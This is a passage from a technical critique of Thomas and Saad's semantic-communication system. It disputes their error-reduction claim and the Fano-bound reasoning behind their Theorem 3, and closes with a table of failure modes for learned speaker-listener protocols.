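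That baseline would also help in judging the 95% figure. If 10% of bits are flipped, a single-bit answer is wrong 10% of the time. Sending it seven times and taking the majority lowers the error to 0.27%, a reduction of 97%, with no causal reasoning or learned code. A large percentage reduction in error is therefore easy to achieve when the listener needs so little information, although repetition might not beat Thomas and Saad's system, which has to work out the answer as well as send it. Their experiments support the case for sending only what the task requires, but don't show how much the game itself adds.

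### Why Theorem 3 doesn't prove a lower error rate

In Theorem 3, Thomas and Saad compare the error of their system with that of a classical one. Both bounds are based on Fano's inequality, which limits how often a listener can be right when some uncertainty about the state remains. For the classical system, the bound is

P_e ≥ [H(z_c|ẑ_c) − 1] / log₂|W|

Here P_e is the probability of reconstructing the wrong state, z_c is the true state, ẑ_c is the reconstruction, and |W| is the number of states. For their own system, the bound is

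S_e ≥ [H(z|ẑ) − H(e|ẑ)] / log₂|W|

S_e is the probability of a semantic error, and e is the set of conclusions that the reconstruction misses. The theorem states that the second bound is never higher than the first. Thomas and Saad infer that reasoning can make their system more reliable.

But the actual error can be much higher than the lower bound. Suppose there are four equally likely states with no conclusions in common. A classical speaker sends nothing, so the listener is wrong 75% of the time, and the bound is (2 − 1)/2 = 50%. A semantic speaker uses a different signal for each state, but the listener consistently reads every signal as the wrong state. Each reconstruction still identifies the true state to anyone who knows the pattern, so both entropies are 0 and the bound is 0%. Yet the actual error is 100%, which is higher than the classical system's 75% even though the bound is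 lower.

The proof of the theorem also has a gap. It needs the entropy of the semantic error to be at least 1 bit, but that entropy is 0 for a system that never makes a mistake. If neither system makes mistakes, the semantic bound is 0 and the classical bound is negative, which reverses the order stated in the theorem.

A weaker claim is true and can be proved without entropy. A system's semantic error can't exceed its own state error, because if the listener reconstructs the right state, the conclusions that follow from it are also right. To compare two different systems, Thomas and Saad would also have to show that the *highest* possible error of their system is below the *lowest* possible error of the classical one.

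### A checklist for a learned protocol

| Failure | Visible sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The listener ignores the signal | Changing the signal doesn't change the act in any context | Pooling, or a task the listener can do without help |
| The listener misreads the code | The listener reacts to informative signals but does worse than without them | The players learned different codes |
| Some relevant states share a signal | The listener keeps confusing the same states | Partial pooling, or too few signals |
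| The listener lacks the context | The same signal is read correctly in some contexts and wrongly in others | The speaker relies on something the listener can't see |
| Unrelated states share a signal | Discrimination works, but reconstructions are far from the truth | Training only with randomly chosen alternatives |
| The code doesn't generalise | Success falls with new states or more candidates | Too few training states, or contexts that were too easy |
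| The code works only for one pair | Success falls to chance with a new partner | Separate runs settled on different conventions |
| The code is fragile | Success collapses after a few symbols are lost or changed | Training on a perfect channel, or with a different kind of noise |
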